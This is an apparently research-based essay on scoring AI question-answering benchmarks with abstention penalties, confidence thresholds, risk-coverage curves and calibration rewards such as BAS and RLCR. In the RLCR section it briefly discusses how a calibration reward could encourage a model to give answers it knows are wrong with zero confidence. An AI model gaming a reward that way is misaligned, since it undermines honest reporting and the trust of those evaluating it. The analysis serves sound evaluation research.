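Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, proved a matching result for binary classifiers. If the probabilities are calibrated, the way to maximise F1 is to label an item positive when its probability of being positive is at least half the best achievable F1. F1 differs slightly from SimpleQA's score because it counts correct positive labels as a share of the truly positive items, while SimpleQA counts correct answers as a share of all questions. The rule is the same because each additional positive label, like each additional attempt, adds 1 to the score's denominator. Since F1 can't exceed 1, the threshold can't exceed 0.5.

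Lipton and colleagues showed that the best decision about one item depends on the other items in the batch, and this carries over to SimpleQA. Suppose we add 100 questions to the example that the model is certain to get right. Answering the first four groups along with the new questions then gives an F-score of 0.816, while answering only the first three along with them gives 0.817. The threshold for answering has risen to 0.408, so the model should no longer answer the fourth group, although those questions have not changed. Under a fixed penalty, the added questions would not affect whether the model should answer the fourth group.

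Second, a model that can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones gets its highest expected F-score by answering every question. If each answer has a 5% chance of being right, answering everything gives an expected F-score of 5%, even though about 95% of the answers are wrong. Answering a random half of the questions lowers the score to 3.3%.

On the plot of error mass against coverage, lines of equal score are parallel under a fixed penalty. Lines of equal F-score are also straight, but they all pass through the point where coverage and error mass are both −1, and the line for a score of $F$ has a slope of $1-F/2$. A model with a low score is therefore on a steep line and can raise its score by accepting many errors for a few more right answers.

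Claude 3 Haiku, for example, had an F-score of 8.2%, so any guess with more than a 4.1% chance of being right would have raised it. If it had answered the 75.3% of questions it skipped and got a tenth of them right, its F-score would have risen to 12.6%, but its wrong answers would have gone from 19.6% of the test to 87.4%.

### Rescoring with a fixed penalty

Wei and colleagues proposed the penalised score from the previous section as an alternative without this loophole. They wrote the penalty as $p$, called the choice of its value "somewhat arbitrary" and left it to the user. Unlike the F-score, a fixed penalty sets the same threshold for every model.

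In one of their examples, a model that answers every question and gets 30% right has an F-score of 30%. A model that gets about 19% of all questions right, and 80% of those it attempts, has the same F-score. But the first model gets 70% of the test wrong, and the second less than 5%. At λ = 1, they score −40 and about 14.

Rescoring the 2024 results gives the following, with the penalised scores in points per 100 questions.

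| Model (2024) | F-score | F/2 | Score at λ = 1 | Score at λ = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 8.2% | 4.1% | −14.5 | −171.3 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 9.2% | 4.6% | −13.6 | −168.0 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 29.3% | 14.7% | −13.4 | −308.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 35.0% | 17.5% | −7.2 | −296.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 8.6% | 4.3% | −81.9 | −805.9 |
| GPT-4o | 38.4% | 19.2% | −22.6 | −509.0 |
| o1-mini | 9.4% | 4.7% | −55.3 | −562.5 |
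| o1-preview | 44.8% | 22.4% | −5.4 | −390.2 |

A model that always abstains would score 0. All eight models score below that at λ = 9, and also at λ = 1, because none was right on more than half of its attempts. As the penalty falls, o1-preview is the first to score above 0, once λ is below 0.89, its ratio of right answers to wrong ones.

These scores show that the models answered too many questions for either penalty, but not how well they could have done. SimpleQA has a closed rubric, so its questions didn't state that an error would lose 9 points. o1-preview's best possible score at λ = 9 depends on the low-coverage part of its curve, which can't be determined from its one point.

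### SimpleQA Verified

In *SimpleQA Verified* (2025), Haas, Yona and colleagues at Google cut the test to 1,000 questions, removing near-duplicates (119 of the original questions were about when Colombian municipalities were founded) and correcting faulty answers. They kept the three grades and the F-score but changed how the grader assigns the grades.

To find unclear cases, they graded each response ten times and read the ones whose grades varied most. Some were evasive. When asked for the full name of a Colombian footballer, one model replied that it couldn't find such a player and suggested reasons why. The grader sometimes counted this as an attempt and sometimes didn't. The new prompt includes more examples of evasion, all marked as not attempted.

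The prompt also changes how the grader treats multiple answers. If a response mentions several candidates but settles on one, the grader judges that one. If it doesn't settle on one, it counts as not attempted. The original prompt marks the response that lists three pairs of names for Obama's children as incorrect, but this prompt counts it as an abstention. Under a penalty, that response would lose no points instead of λ, and the model's coverage would fall.

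Haas and colleagues also specified an acceptable range for many numerical answers. This raised the F-score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from 56.5% to 58.4% on the same 1,073 questions, at a late stage of the filtering. A model's position on the plot therefore depends partly on the grader.

In the published results, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest F-score, 55.6%. Four of the 13 models were right on more than half of their attempts, which gives them a positive score at λ = 1. Because the F-score has a low threshold, DeepSeek R1 (33.3%) ranked above Claude Opus 4 (28.3%), although DeepSeek R1 was wrong on 63.7% of all questions and Claude Opus 4 on 16.3%.

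Scores have since risen. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that accuracy on SimpleQA Verified without web search rose from 54.5% with Gemini 2.5 Pro to 72.1% with Gemini 3 Pro. The original SimpleQA questions are much easier with search. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* describes a test of the AI summaries above Google's search results, in which 91% of the answers to the 4,326 questions were right in February 2026.

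Developers now also report penalised scores. In its 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic scored SimpleQA Verified as correct answers minus incorrect ones, which is a penalty of 1. Mythos Preview scored highest of the Claude models tested, which Anthropic took as a sign of better calibration. But the score also rises when a model knows more. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an online summary of the card, Mythos Preview got 70.2% of the questions right and Claude Opus 4.6 about 46%. A model that gets 70.2% right scores at least 40.4, even if it never abstains and gets the other 29.8% wrong.

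Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 applies the same penalty to AA-Omniscience, another test of factual recall. Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 and gave more right answers and more wrong ones, and the two scores were within the margin of error. A single point for each model doesn't show whether the newer model moved along much the same risk-coverage curve or has a different curve that happens to give a similar score.

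The research group Epoch AI tries to eliminate abstention. Its *SimpleQA Verified* page reports plain accuracy, and since August 2026 Epoch AI has told models with each question that the test is a guessing game with no penalty for being wrong. Without this instruction, Claude Haiku 4.5 had declined to answer 82% of the questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 64% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 2%. Across the models that Epoch AI retested, the average share of questions declined fell from 15% to under 1%.

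A few words in the prompt turned nearly all the abstentions into answers. So a "not attempted" grade usually means that the model could have offered an answer but didn't under that particular prompt, perhaps because of low confidence or a general habit of caution. Epoch AI's version puts every model near full coverage, so accuracy fairly compares how much they know, but it no longer tests whether they can choose which questions to skip.

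## When does a different penalty change which model ranks first?

Suppose two models have taken a test that did not mention a penalty, so their right and wrong answers are fixed. As the penalty λ rises, each model's penalised score falls in a straight line from its accuracy, at a rate equal to its error mass. Two straight lines cross at most once, so the models can swap places at most once.

### The penalty at which two models tie

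Let $c_A$ and $c_B$ be the shares of all questions that models A and B answer correctly, and $e_A$ and $e_B$ the shares they answer wrongly. The scores are equal when $c_A - \lambda e_A = c_B - \lambda e_B$, which gives

$$\lambda^* = \frac{c_A - c_B}{e_A - e_B}.$$

If A has more right answers and more wrong ones than B, A ranks first when the penalty is below this value and B ranks first when it is above. If A has more right answers and fewer wrong ones, the formula gives a negative number, and no penalty puts B ahead.

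The matching confidence threshold is

$$t^* = \frac{\lambda^*}{1+\lambda^*} = \frac{c_A - c_B}{(c_A+e_A)-(c_B+e_B)}.$$

The denominator is the difference in coverage, so $t^*$ is the net share of A's extra answers that are right. The rule for a single question also applies to the whole batch, so the extra answers help if more than a fraction $t$ of them are right.

Kalai and colleagues ran two of OpenAI's smaller models on SimpleQA with a closed rubric:

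| Model | Correct | Wrong | Not attempted | Selective risk | Score at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | 56.5% | −4.8 |
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | 78.9% | −56.2 |

o4-mini leads on accuracy by 4.6 points and has 56.0 points more wrong answers, so the two tie at λ = 4.6/56.0, or about 0.08. The threshold is also about 0.08. o4-mini ranks first only if a wrong answer costs less than a twelfth of what a right one earns. Even the F-score, with its low threshold, puts GPT-5-mini ahead, by 23.4% to 20.9%. o4-mini's lead in accuracy came from guessing more often, since GPT-5-mini was slightly the more accurate of the two when the prompt said that errors cost nothing.

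Kalai and colleagues also scored four larger models on the same questions, at penalties of 0 and 1. Subtracting the second score from the first gives the share of wrong answers.

| Model | Score at λ = 0 | Score at λ = 1 | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 43 | 28% |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 5 | 44% |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 2 | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 7 | 30% |

Gemini 3 Pro has the most right answers and the fewest wrong ones, so it leads the other three at every penalty. Claude Opus 4.5 has the lowest accuracy, but it passes Grok 4 at a penalty of about 0.7 and GPT-5 at about 0.9.

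### Curves that cross

The tie formula assumes that the models would give the same answers under any penalty. If the models adjust to the penalty, each moves along its own risk-coverage curve, and their ranking depends on the best point on each curve for that penalty.

If A's curve lies below B's at every coverage level, no penalty can rank B above A, as long as each model is scored at its best point for that penalty. At any coverage above zero, A gives fewer wrong answers than B and so scores higher. The two can tie only at a score of zero, when the penalty is so heavy that both models should abstain on everything.

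A different penalty can change which model ranks first when the models' risk-coverage curves cross. Let A be the model from the 100-question example, whose chances of being right in its five groups are 0.95, 0.80, 0.60, 0.40 and 0.15. Let B be a model that is more accurate overall but whose confidence is worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, with chances of 0.85, 0.80, 0.65, 0.65 and 0.55. At 20% coverage, selective risk is 5% for A and 15% for B. At full coverage, it is 42% for A and 30% for B. The curves cross at 64% coverage.

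| Penalty λ | A's best coverage | A's score | B's best coverage | B's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 58 | 100% | **70** |
| 1 | 60% | 34 | 100% | **40** |
| 3 | 40% | **20** | 40% | 12 |
| 9 | 20% | **10** | 0% | 0 |

The models tie at λ = 1.5, with 27.5 points each. At this penalty, a single equal-score line touches both curves on the plot of error mass against coverage. It touches B's curve at 80% coverage and A's between 40% and 60%, so neither model operates at the coverage where the curves cross.

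This reversal would disappear if both models had to answer every question. B would have 70 right answers and 30 wrong ones, while A would have 58 and 42, so by the tie formula B would rank first at every penalty. A ranks first under heavy penalties only because it is better at withholding the answers that are likely to be wrong.

If two models' curves cross, some change in the penalty is guaranteed to reverse their ranking, provided each model's extra answers get steadily less reliable as coverage grows. If a curve has a dent, like the one from swapping two groups in the earlier example, the equal-score lines pass over it, so a crossing inside the dent may not affect the ranking. If the curves cross twice, the ranking can also reverse twice as the penalty rises, which can't happen when each model's results are fixed.

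### Reversals caused by a badly placed threshold

A model with a better curve can also lose its lead by answering too many or too few questions. Suppose model C's chances of being correct are 0.90, 0.70, 0.55, 0.30 and 0.10. Its risk is higher than A's at every coverage level, so A should win at every penalty if both models use their best cutoffs. But if A has the inflated confidence described earlier, it answers all 100 questions at λ = 1, while C judges its chances accurately and answers 60. A leads by 58 to 51 with no penalty, but C leads by 26 to 16 at λ = 1. With the best cutoff, A would score 34 and regain the lead.

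When two models' risk-coverage curves cross, the better choice depends on how serious an error is. If the ranking changes only because a model's threshold is in the wrong place, a developer may be able to correct it with a new cutoff or a different prompt, and then use the model with the better curve.

One point per model allows only a rough test of which case applies. To reach GPT-5-mini's point on the SimpleQA plot, o4-mini would have to keep 78% of its right answers and only 27% of its wrong ones. If o4-mini's ROC curve is concave, that requires an AUROC of at least (1 + 0.78 − 0.27)/2, or about 0.75, which is within the range of 0.70 to 0.85 in Yona and colleagues' review. So o4-mini may have had a usable ranking of its answers but not abstained, or it may have had a worse risk-coverage curve.

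### Scores that fix the penalty at 1

Several current scores subtract wrong answers from right ones, which sets λ = 1 and a threshold of 50%. One is the "net score" in Anthropic's system cards. Kalai and colleagues consider a 50% threshold arguably better than the usual 0%, but not right for every use. In their example, a made-up acronym expansion does less harm than a made-up elevator capacity limit.

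The best-known leaderboard of this kind comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes its original test of 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. An automated system based on GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources and filtered out the easy and ambiguous ones. Models answer without tools such as web search.

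The score, called the Omniscience Index, is

$$\text{OI} = 100\cdot\frac{c-i}{c+p+i+a},$$

where $c$, $p$, $i$ and $a$ are the numbers of correct answers, partially correct answers, incorrect answers and abstentions. An answer is partially correct if it is accurate but not at the right level of detail, such as "25" when the reference answer is 24.8. Partial answers earn nothing and lose nothing, but they stay in the denominator, so they affect the score exactly as abstentions do.

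This slightly lowers the confidence a model needs to justify answering. Answering scores higher on average than abstaining when the answer is more likely to be correct than incorrect, even if its chance of being correct is below 50%. For example, an answer with a 45% chance of being correct, 15% of being partially correct and 40% of being incorrect gains 0.05 points on average.

The prompt instructs the model to give only the answer, and to be clear if it doesn't know or needs more context, because "it is better that you say this than get the wrong answer". This ranks abstaining above a wrong answer but doesn't specify the penalty for one. A model could follow the instruction with a threshold of 10% or 90%, so its score partly depends on how close its default threshold is to 50%.

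In the first results, Grok 4 and GPT-5 had the highest accuracy, 39%, but Claude 4.1 Opus led the index with 36% accuracy and a score of 4.8. The published figures imply that Claude answered about 31% of the questions wrongly, Grok 4 39% and GPT-5 49%. Claude therefore overtakes GPT-5 once the penalty per wrong answer exceeds roughly 0.2, and Grok 4 once it exceeds roughly 0.4.

Only three of the 36 models scored above zero, so a program that always abstained would have ranked fourth. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that a future version could reduce the penalty to 0.5, which would lower the threshold to one third. With that penalty, Claude 4.1 Opus and Grok 4 would have been nearly tied at about 20 points each.

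### The leaders in late 2026

Artificial Analysis has since replaced the test with a second version and renamed the index "Net Score". According to Artificial Analysis, the new version has 3,000 questions and leaves out questions that had become too easy, so its scores are not comparable with the old ones. Tie points are less sensitive to this kind of change. Deleting a question that both models get right lowers both scores but doesn't change the differences between their numbers of right and wrong answers, so they still tie at the same penalty.

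At the start of November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* leaderboard had different leaders for accuracy and net score. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, and a net score of 46, so it answered about 22% of all questions incorrectly. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, 54. Based on its published error figures, it answered about 59% of the questions correctly and about 5% incorrectly.

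| Penalty λ | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | **68** | 59 |
| 0.5 | **57** | 56 |
| 1 | 46 | **54** |
| 3 | 2 | **45** |
| 9 | −130 | **18** |

The two models tie at a penalty of about 0.54, or a threshold of 35%. Because the published figures are rounded, the tie could be anywhere from about 0.48 to 0.60. Jackson and colleagues suggested a penalty of 0.5, which falls inside that range, so it is unclear which model would rank first under their penalty.

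The prompt stated no penalty, so Claude Fable 5.1 might do much better at λ = 3 by abstaining more. To match Gemini 4 Carbon's point, it would have to keep 86% of its right answers and only 21% of its wrong ones. By the calculation used for o4-mini, that requires an AUROC of at least 0.83, close to the top of the range in Yona and colleagues' review. Gemini 4 Carbon therefore probably leads because it better distinguishes its right answers from its wrong ones, as well as because it abstains more, though confirming this would require the full curves.

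A fixed penalty can also hide a difference between two models. Artificial Analysis (2026) compared Claude Fable 5.1 with its predecessor, Claude Fable 5, on the original questions in September. Fable 5.1 was right on 67.2% and wrong on about 23.8%, while Fable 5 was right on 65.4% and wrong on about 22.0%. Both differences are 1.8 points, so the models tie at λ = 1, the only penalty the index uses. Fable 5.1 leads at any lower penalty and Fable 5 leads at any higher one, although gaps this small could easily come from the choice of questions.

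### Hallucination rate and selective risk

The leaderboard also ranks models by "hallucination rate", which is easy to mistake for selective risk. Both have the number of wrong answers on top, but they divide it by different totals:

$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{i}{p+i+a}, \qquad \text{selective risk} = \frac{i}{c+p+i}.$$

The hallucination rate is the proportion of wrong answers among the questions the model did not get right. A model that answers all 100 questions and gets 99 right has a selective risk of 1% but a hallucination rate of 100%, because its only failure was a wrong answer.

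Two models that took the original test can have their order reversed by the choice of denominator:

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku (2025) | 16% | 22% | 26% | about 58% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (2026) | 67.2% | 23.8% | 72.6% | about 26% |

The selective risks leave out the few partial answers. The models gave wrong answers to nearly the same share of the questions. Claude 4.5 Haiku has the lower hallucination rate because it failed to give a right answer far more often, and most of those failures were abstentions. But when it did answer, it was more likely to be wrong.

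News coverage sometimes gives the wrong denominator for the hallucination rate. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, describes the rate as wrong answers divided by total answers, then reports that Gemini 3 Pro Preview had 54% accuracy and an 88% hallucination rate. These can't be shares of the same total, because they add up to 142%. The correct denominator is the 46% of questions that the model didn't answer correctly. 88% of those is about 40% of all questions, which fits the model's index score of 13.

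The denominator also affects Artificial Analysis's overall ranking of models, the Intelligence Index. The index gives accuracy a weight of 10% and one minus the hallucination rate a weight of 5%, instead of using the net score. As with SimpleQA's F-score, this combination has no fixed penalty, and how confident a model must be for another answer to raise its total depends on its other results. For Gemini 4 Carbon, the answer must have more than about a 58% chance of being right.

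For a model with many right answers and few abstentions, replacing an abstention with a right answer can even lower the combined score. A model with 68 right answers, 22 wrong ones and 10 abstentions, which is about where Claude Fable 5.1 stands, gets 6.80 points for accuracy and 1.56 for the hallucination rate, a total of 8.36 out of 15. If it correctly answers one of the questions it had skipped, the accuracy part rises to 6.90. But the hallucination part falls to 1.45, because the 22 wrong answers are now divided by 31 instead of 32, and the total drops to 8.35. Under the net score, the same right answer would add a full point.

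## Do threshold-free scores avoid choosing a penalty?

If the ranking of models changes with the penalty, it is hard to compare them for general use, where the same model may serve a student looking up a date and a nurse checking a dose. Many researchers therefore summarise the whole risk-coverage curve in one number, which needs no threshold. But the number is an average, and its weights determine how much an error counts at each level of confidence, so choosing them is much like choosing a penalty.

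### Averaging over coverage

The usual summary is AURC, the area under the risk-coverage curve. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) calculates it as the mean of the selective risks for the most confident answer, the two most confident, and so on through the full list. A lower AURC is better. In the 100-question example, the five selective risks of 5%, 12.5%, 21.7%, 31.3% and 42% have a mean of 22.5%.

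Traub and colleagues object that AURC gives too much weight to high-confidence errors. Selective risk has the number of answers given so far as its denominator, which is small at the top of the list. If the $k$-th most confident of $N$ answers is wrong, it adds

$$\frac{1}{N}\left(\frac{1}{k}+\frac{1}{k+1}+\dots+\frac{1}{N}\right)$$

to AURC. With 100 answers, an error at the very top adds 5.2 percentage points and one at the very bottom adds 0.01. Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues (2025), in *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve*, derived the weight for a very large test. An error counts $-\ln(1-G)$ times, where $G$ is the share of answers with lower confidence. The average weight is 1, so AURC is the ordinary error rate with the weight moved towards confident errors. An error in the middle of the list counts 0.69 times, one at the 99th percentile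 counts 4.6 times, and there is no upper limit.

Traub and colleagues propose averaging error mass instead, which gives the area under the generalised risk-coverage curve (AUGRC). A wrong answer at rank $k$ adds $(N-k+1)/N^2$ to this score, an amount that falls in equal steps down the list. In the example, the mean of the five error masses is 17.2%.

| Group | Errors | Points each error adds to AURC | Group's total | Points each error adds to AUGRC | Group's total |
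|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2.28 | 2.3 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Second | 4 | 1.28 | 5.1 | 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Third | 8 | 0.78 | 6.3 | 0.6 | 4.8 |
| Fourth | 12 | 0.45 | 5.4 | 0.4 | 4.8 |
| Fifth | 17 | 0.20 | 3.4 | 0.2 | 3.4 |
| **All** | **42** | | **22.5** | | **17.2** |

A test with four answers shows the disagreement clearly. Suppose we rank each model's answers from most to least confident. One model's are wrong, right, right, wrong, and the other's are right, wrong, wrong, right. Both models are right half the time and have an AUROC of 0.5, no better than chance. AUGRC is 31% for both. AURC is 58% for the first model and 42% for the second, because the first model's most confident answer was wrong.

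AUGRC depends on accuracy and AUROC alone:

$$\text{AUGRC} = (1-\text{AUROC})\cdot\text{acc}\cdot(1-\text{acc}) + \tfrac12(1-\text{acc})^2.$$

This is half the probability that, of two answers drawn at random, either both are wrong or only one is wrong and it has the higher confidence. In the example it is 13.0%. The five-step average is 17.2% because it uses the curve only at the end of each group, whereas 13.0% is the area when coverage rises smoothly, with ties broken at random. AURC calculated the same smooth way is 19.2%.

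Traub and colleagues compared 13 ways of scoring confidence on six image datasets. Switching from AURC to AUGRC changed the top three methods on five of the six. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, one method had higher accuracy and better ranking than another but a worse AURC. This was caused by only a few of its 446 errors, the most confident ones, which it made on photographs that were ambiguous or mislabeled. AURC can therefore magnify the effect of wrong labels.

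Still, a user who accepts only the most confident answers has good reason to care more about errors at the top of the list. The two models from the previous section whose curves cross, A (the running example) and B, show what is at stake in the choice:

| Lower is better | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate at full coverage | 42% | **30%** |
| AURC, smooth coverage | **19.2%** | 21.1% |
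| AUGRC, smooth coverage | 13.0% | **12.0%** |

A is better under penalties above 1.5 and B under lower ones. AURC agrees with the strict user and AUGRC with the lenient one. (With five-step averages, the models nearly tie on AURC, at 22.5% and 22.4%, so even the way of approximating the area can decide the ranking.)

### The model sets its own weights

Averaging evenly over coverage also implies different penalties for different models. At 80% coverage, model A's last answers had a 0.40 chance of being right, and its next ones would have a 0.15 chance. Stopping there is best if the penalty is between about 0.2 and 0.7. For model B, the chances are 0.65 and 0.55, so stopping at 80% is best if the penalty is between about 1.2 and 1.9. At this coverage, the average therefore compares A's results for a user who minds errors little with B's results for a user who minds them more.

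*A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) discusses the same objection to AUROC, which the statistician David Hand raised in 2009. If the scores are calibrated, AUROC can be written as an average loss from bad decisions, with thresholds drawn from the model's own scores. In a medical test, the assumed seriousness of missing a cancer would then depend on the model. The objection also applies to AUGRC, which is a linear function of AUROC when accuracy is fixed. *One Score, Two Decisions* (2026), a study of selective prediction for rare diseases, confirmed this relationship in its own results to within 0.00001. It compared two confidence scores for the same predictions, so accuracy was equal and AUGRC gave no information beyond AUROC. In one comparison, one score did better on the whole-curve measure and the other did better by 8.2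 percentage points at the 10% operating point, though neither gap was large enough to be conclusive.

AURC and AUGRC also do not detect inflated confidence when the order of the answers stays the same, because both use only that order. The inflated confidences in the earlier example lowered the penalised score at λ = 3 from 20 to −68 but leave AURC and AUGRC unchanged.

### Averaging over penalties

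An average has to use the confidence values themselves to detect inflated confidence. In *BAS*, Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) average the penalised score over every threshold $t$ from 0 to 1, weighting each equally. They call the result the Behavioral Alignment Score (BAS).

Suppose a model gives an answer with stated confidence $s$. At each threshold up to $s$, the answer counts, earning 1 point if it is right and losing $t/(1-t)$ points if it is wrong. At each threshold above $s$, the model abstains and earns 0. The average is therefore

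$$\int_0^s 1\,dt = s \quad\text{for a right answer}, \qquad -\int_0^s \frac{t}{1-t}\,dt = s+\ln(1-s) \quad\text{for a wrong one}.$$

If the answer's true chance of being right is $p$, the expected score for stating confidence $s$ is $s+(1-p)\ln(1-s)$. Its slope in $s$ is $(p-s)/(1-s)$, which is positive when $s$ is below $p$ and negative when $s$ is above it. The expected score is therefore highest when $s=p$. A scoring rule with this property is called proper.

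| Group | True chance | BAS if stated honestly | Inflated confidence | BAS if inflated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.76 |
| Second | 0.80 | 0.48 | 0.95 | 0.35 |
| Third | 0.60 | 0.23 | 0.90 | −0.02 |
| Fourth | 0.40 | 0.09 | 0.85 | −0.29 |
| Fifth | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.80 | −0.57 |
| **Mean** | | **0.32** | | **0.05** |

Inflating the confidences removes most of the score, while AURC stays at 22.5%.

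BAS gives only a tenth of its weight to thresholds above 0.9, but the penalties there start at 9 and have no upper limit. A wrong answer with a confidence of 0.99 loses 3.6 points, 2.2 of them from that top tenth. At a confidence of 1 the loss would be infinite, so Wu and colleagues cap the stated confidence at 0.9999. The choice of cap sets the most that a wrong answer can lose, which is 8.2 points at 0.9999 and would be 5.9 at 0.999. *Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (2026), which uses BAS to evaluate AI agents, warns that a single error with near-certain confidence can dominate the score.

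### BAS on twelve models

Wu and colleagues asked twelve models, mostly from 2024 and 2025, to answer every question and state a confidence. The questions came from SimpleQA, MedQA (medical exam questions) and AIME (a mathematics competition). Five of the models show the range of results:

| Model | SimpleQA accuracy | SimpleQA AURC | SimpleQA BAS | MedQA BAS | AIME BAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
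| DeepSeek-R1 | 29.9% | 0.60 | −0.48 | 0.76 | 0.45 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 12.0% | 0.77 | −0.66 | 0.74 | 0.57 |
| Mistral Medium | 20.2% | 0.74 | −1.26 | 0.57 | −1.42 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 19.4% | 0.75 | −2.97 | 0.57 | −3.81 |
| GPT-4o mini | 8.9% | 0.89 | −3.86 | 0.48 | −5.01 |

All twelve models scored below zero on SimpleQA and above zero on MedQA. A negative score means that users with thresholds spread evenly from 0 to 1 would have done better on average by ignoring the model than by trusting its stated confidence.

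Llama 3.3 and Mistral Medium have nearly equal accuracy, AURC and average calibration error (68.1% and 68.8%) on SimpleQA, but their BAS differs by 1.7 points. More of Llama 3.3's wrong answers had a stated confidence close to 1. BAS weighs an error by its stated confidence, whereas AURC weighs it by its position in the list of answers ranked by confidence. AURC therefore heavily penalizes an error at the top of the list even if its stated confidence was only 0.6, and treats 0.99 and 0.9999 alike if they occupy the same position. This is why Traub and colleagues can complain that AURC weighs confident errors too heavily while Wu and colleagues complain that it misses them.

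Much of the loss was easy to avoid. When Wu and colleagues asked the models for three candidate answers with a probability for each, and kept the most probable one, Llama 3.3's score rose from −2.97 to −0.25 and GPT-4o mini's from −3.86 to −0.42. Accuracy and AURC hardly changed. They also corrected the confidences with isotonic regression, which fits a non-decreasing curve from stated confidence to accuracy on separate questions. This raised Llama 3.3 to 0.024 and GPT-4o mini to 0.001. In a further test with GPT-oss-120B, 50 to 100 questions gave most of the gain.

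Those corrected scores are close to what the models would have earned with no ability to rank their answers. A model that is right 19.4% of the time and states 0.194 for every answer has a BAS of 0.020, and one that is right 8.9% of the time and always states 0.089 has a BAS of 0.004. Recalibration stopped the losses from overconfidence, but these models' stated confidence barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

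### The scale changes the average

BAS averages the penalty version of the score across thresholds. The credit version gives 1 for a correct answer, $t$ for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer. Both versions rank models identically at any single threshold, but averaging the credit version gives less weight to strict thresholds.

Averaging the credit version gives

$$s+\frac{1-s^2}{2} \quad\text{for a right answer}, \qquad \frac{1-s^2}{2} \quad\text{for a wrong one}.$$

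Both equal $(1+R)/2$, where

$$R = \text{correctness} - (s-\text{correctness})^2$$

and correctness is 1 or 0. The version that Terven and colleagues use, which pays 1 − t, 0 and −t, averages to $R/2$ and so always ranks models the same way as the credit version. The squared error in $R$ is the Brier score, a standard measure of forecasts since 1950. It can't exceed 1, so the largest possible loss from a confident error is limited.

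The choice between these scales can reverse a ranking. Take a weaker model that is right on half its questions and honestly states 0.5 for every answer, and compare it with the overconfident version of the example:

| Average over thresholds | Example, honest | Example, inflated | Always states 0.5, right half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty version (BAS) | 0.323 | 0.047 | 0.153 |
| Credit version, (1 + R)/2 | 0.709 | 0.635 | 0.625 |

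The overconfident model ranks below the weaker one on BAS and above it on the credit version. The rankings differ even though both scores weight every threshold equally, because the weights apply to points and a point is worth a different amount on each scale.

### RLCR's reward

*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) had already used $R$ as a reward for training language models. It derived $R$ differently, by adding the Brier score to the usual reward for a right answer, and named the method RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards). The usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lucky guess gets the same reward as an answer the model knows.

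A reward for both accuracy and calibration could encourage a model to give answers it knows are wrong and state zero confidence, since this is perfectly calibrated. Damani and colleagues proved that $R$ doesn't encourage this. For an answer with probability $p$ of being right and stated confidence $s$, the expected reward is $p^2-(s-p)^2$. This is highest when $s=p$, where it equals $p^2$, so answers that are more likely to be right earn more. The proof fails if the logarithmic score replaces the Brier score. An answer with a 30% chance of being right, stated with 30% confidence, then has an expected reward of −0.31, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0.

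The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. For some questions, they removed one or both of those paragraphs to give the model a reason to be unsure.

| Training | Accuracy on HotpotQA | Calibration error | Accuracy on six other tests | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness reward only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
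| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

RLCR lowered accuracy on HotpotQA by about one point and almost eliminated the calibration error. It also improved the ranking of answers, which rescaling the confidences cannot do. AUROC was 0.69, compared with 0.50 after training on correctness alone. On mathematics problems, calibration error fell from 0.26 to 0.10 with nearly equal accuracy.

Most of RLCR's improvement in calibration came from the reward rather than from the prompt to reason about uncertainty before stating a confidence. Giving the same prompt to the model trained only on correctness lowered its calibration error on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34, while the RLCR model without that reasoning step had an error of 0.09. On unfamiliar tests, RLCR's error of 0.21 is still large, and the model sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that contradicted one another.

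### A weight for every threshold

BAS and $R$ belong to one family. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, give each threshold a weight $w(t)$ that is never negative, and average the penalised score with those weights:

$$\text{right: } \int_0^s w(t)\,dt, \qquad \text{wrong: } -\int_0^s \frac{t}{1-t}\,w(t)\,dt.$$

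They proved that, if the weight is continuous and the first integral is finite, stating the true confidence is always among the best choices and a more reliable answer never has a lower expected reward. If $w(t)$ is positive everywhere, the true confidence is the only best choice. This is because the slope of the expected score is now $w(s)(p-s)/(1-s)$, which changes sign only at $s=p$. The weight affects how much a misstated confidence lowers the expected score, but not which confidence is best.

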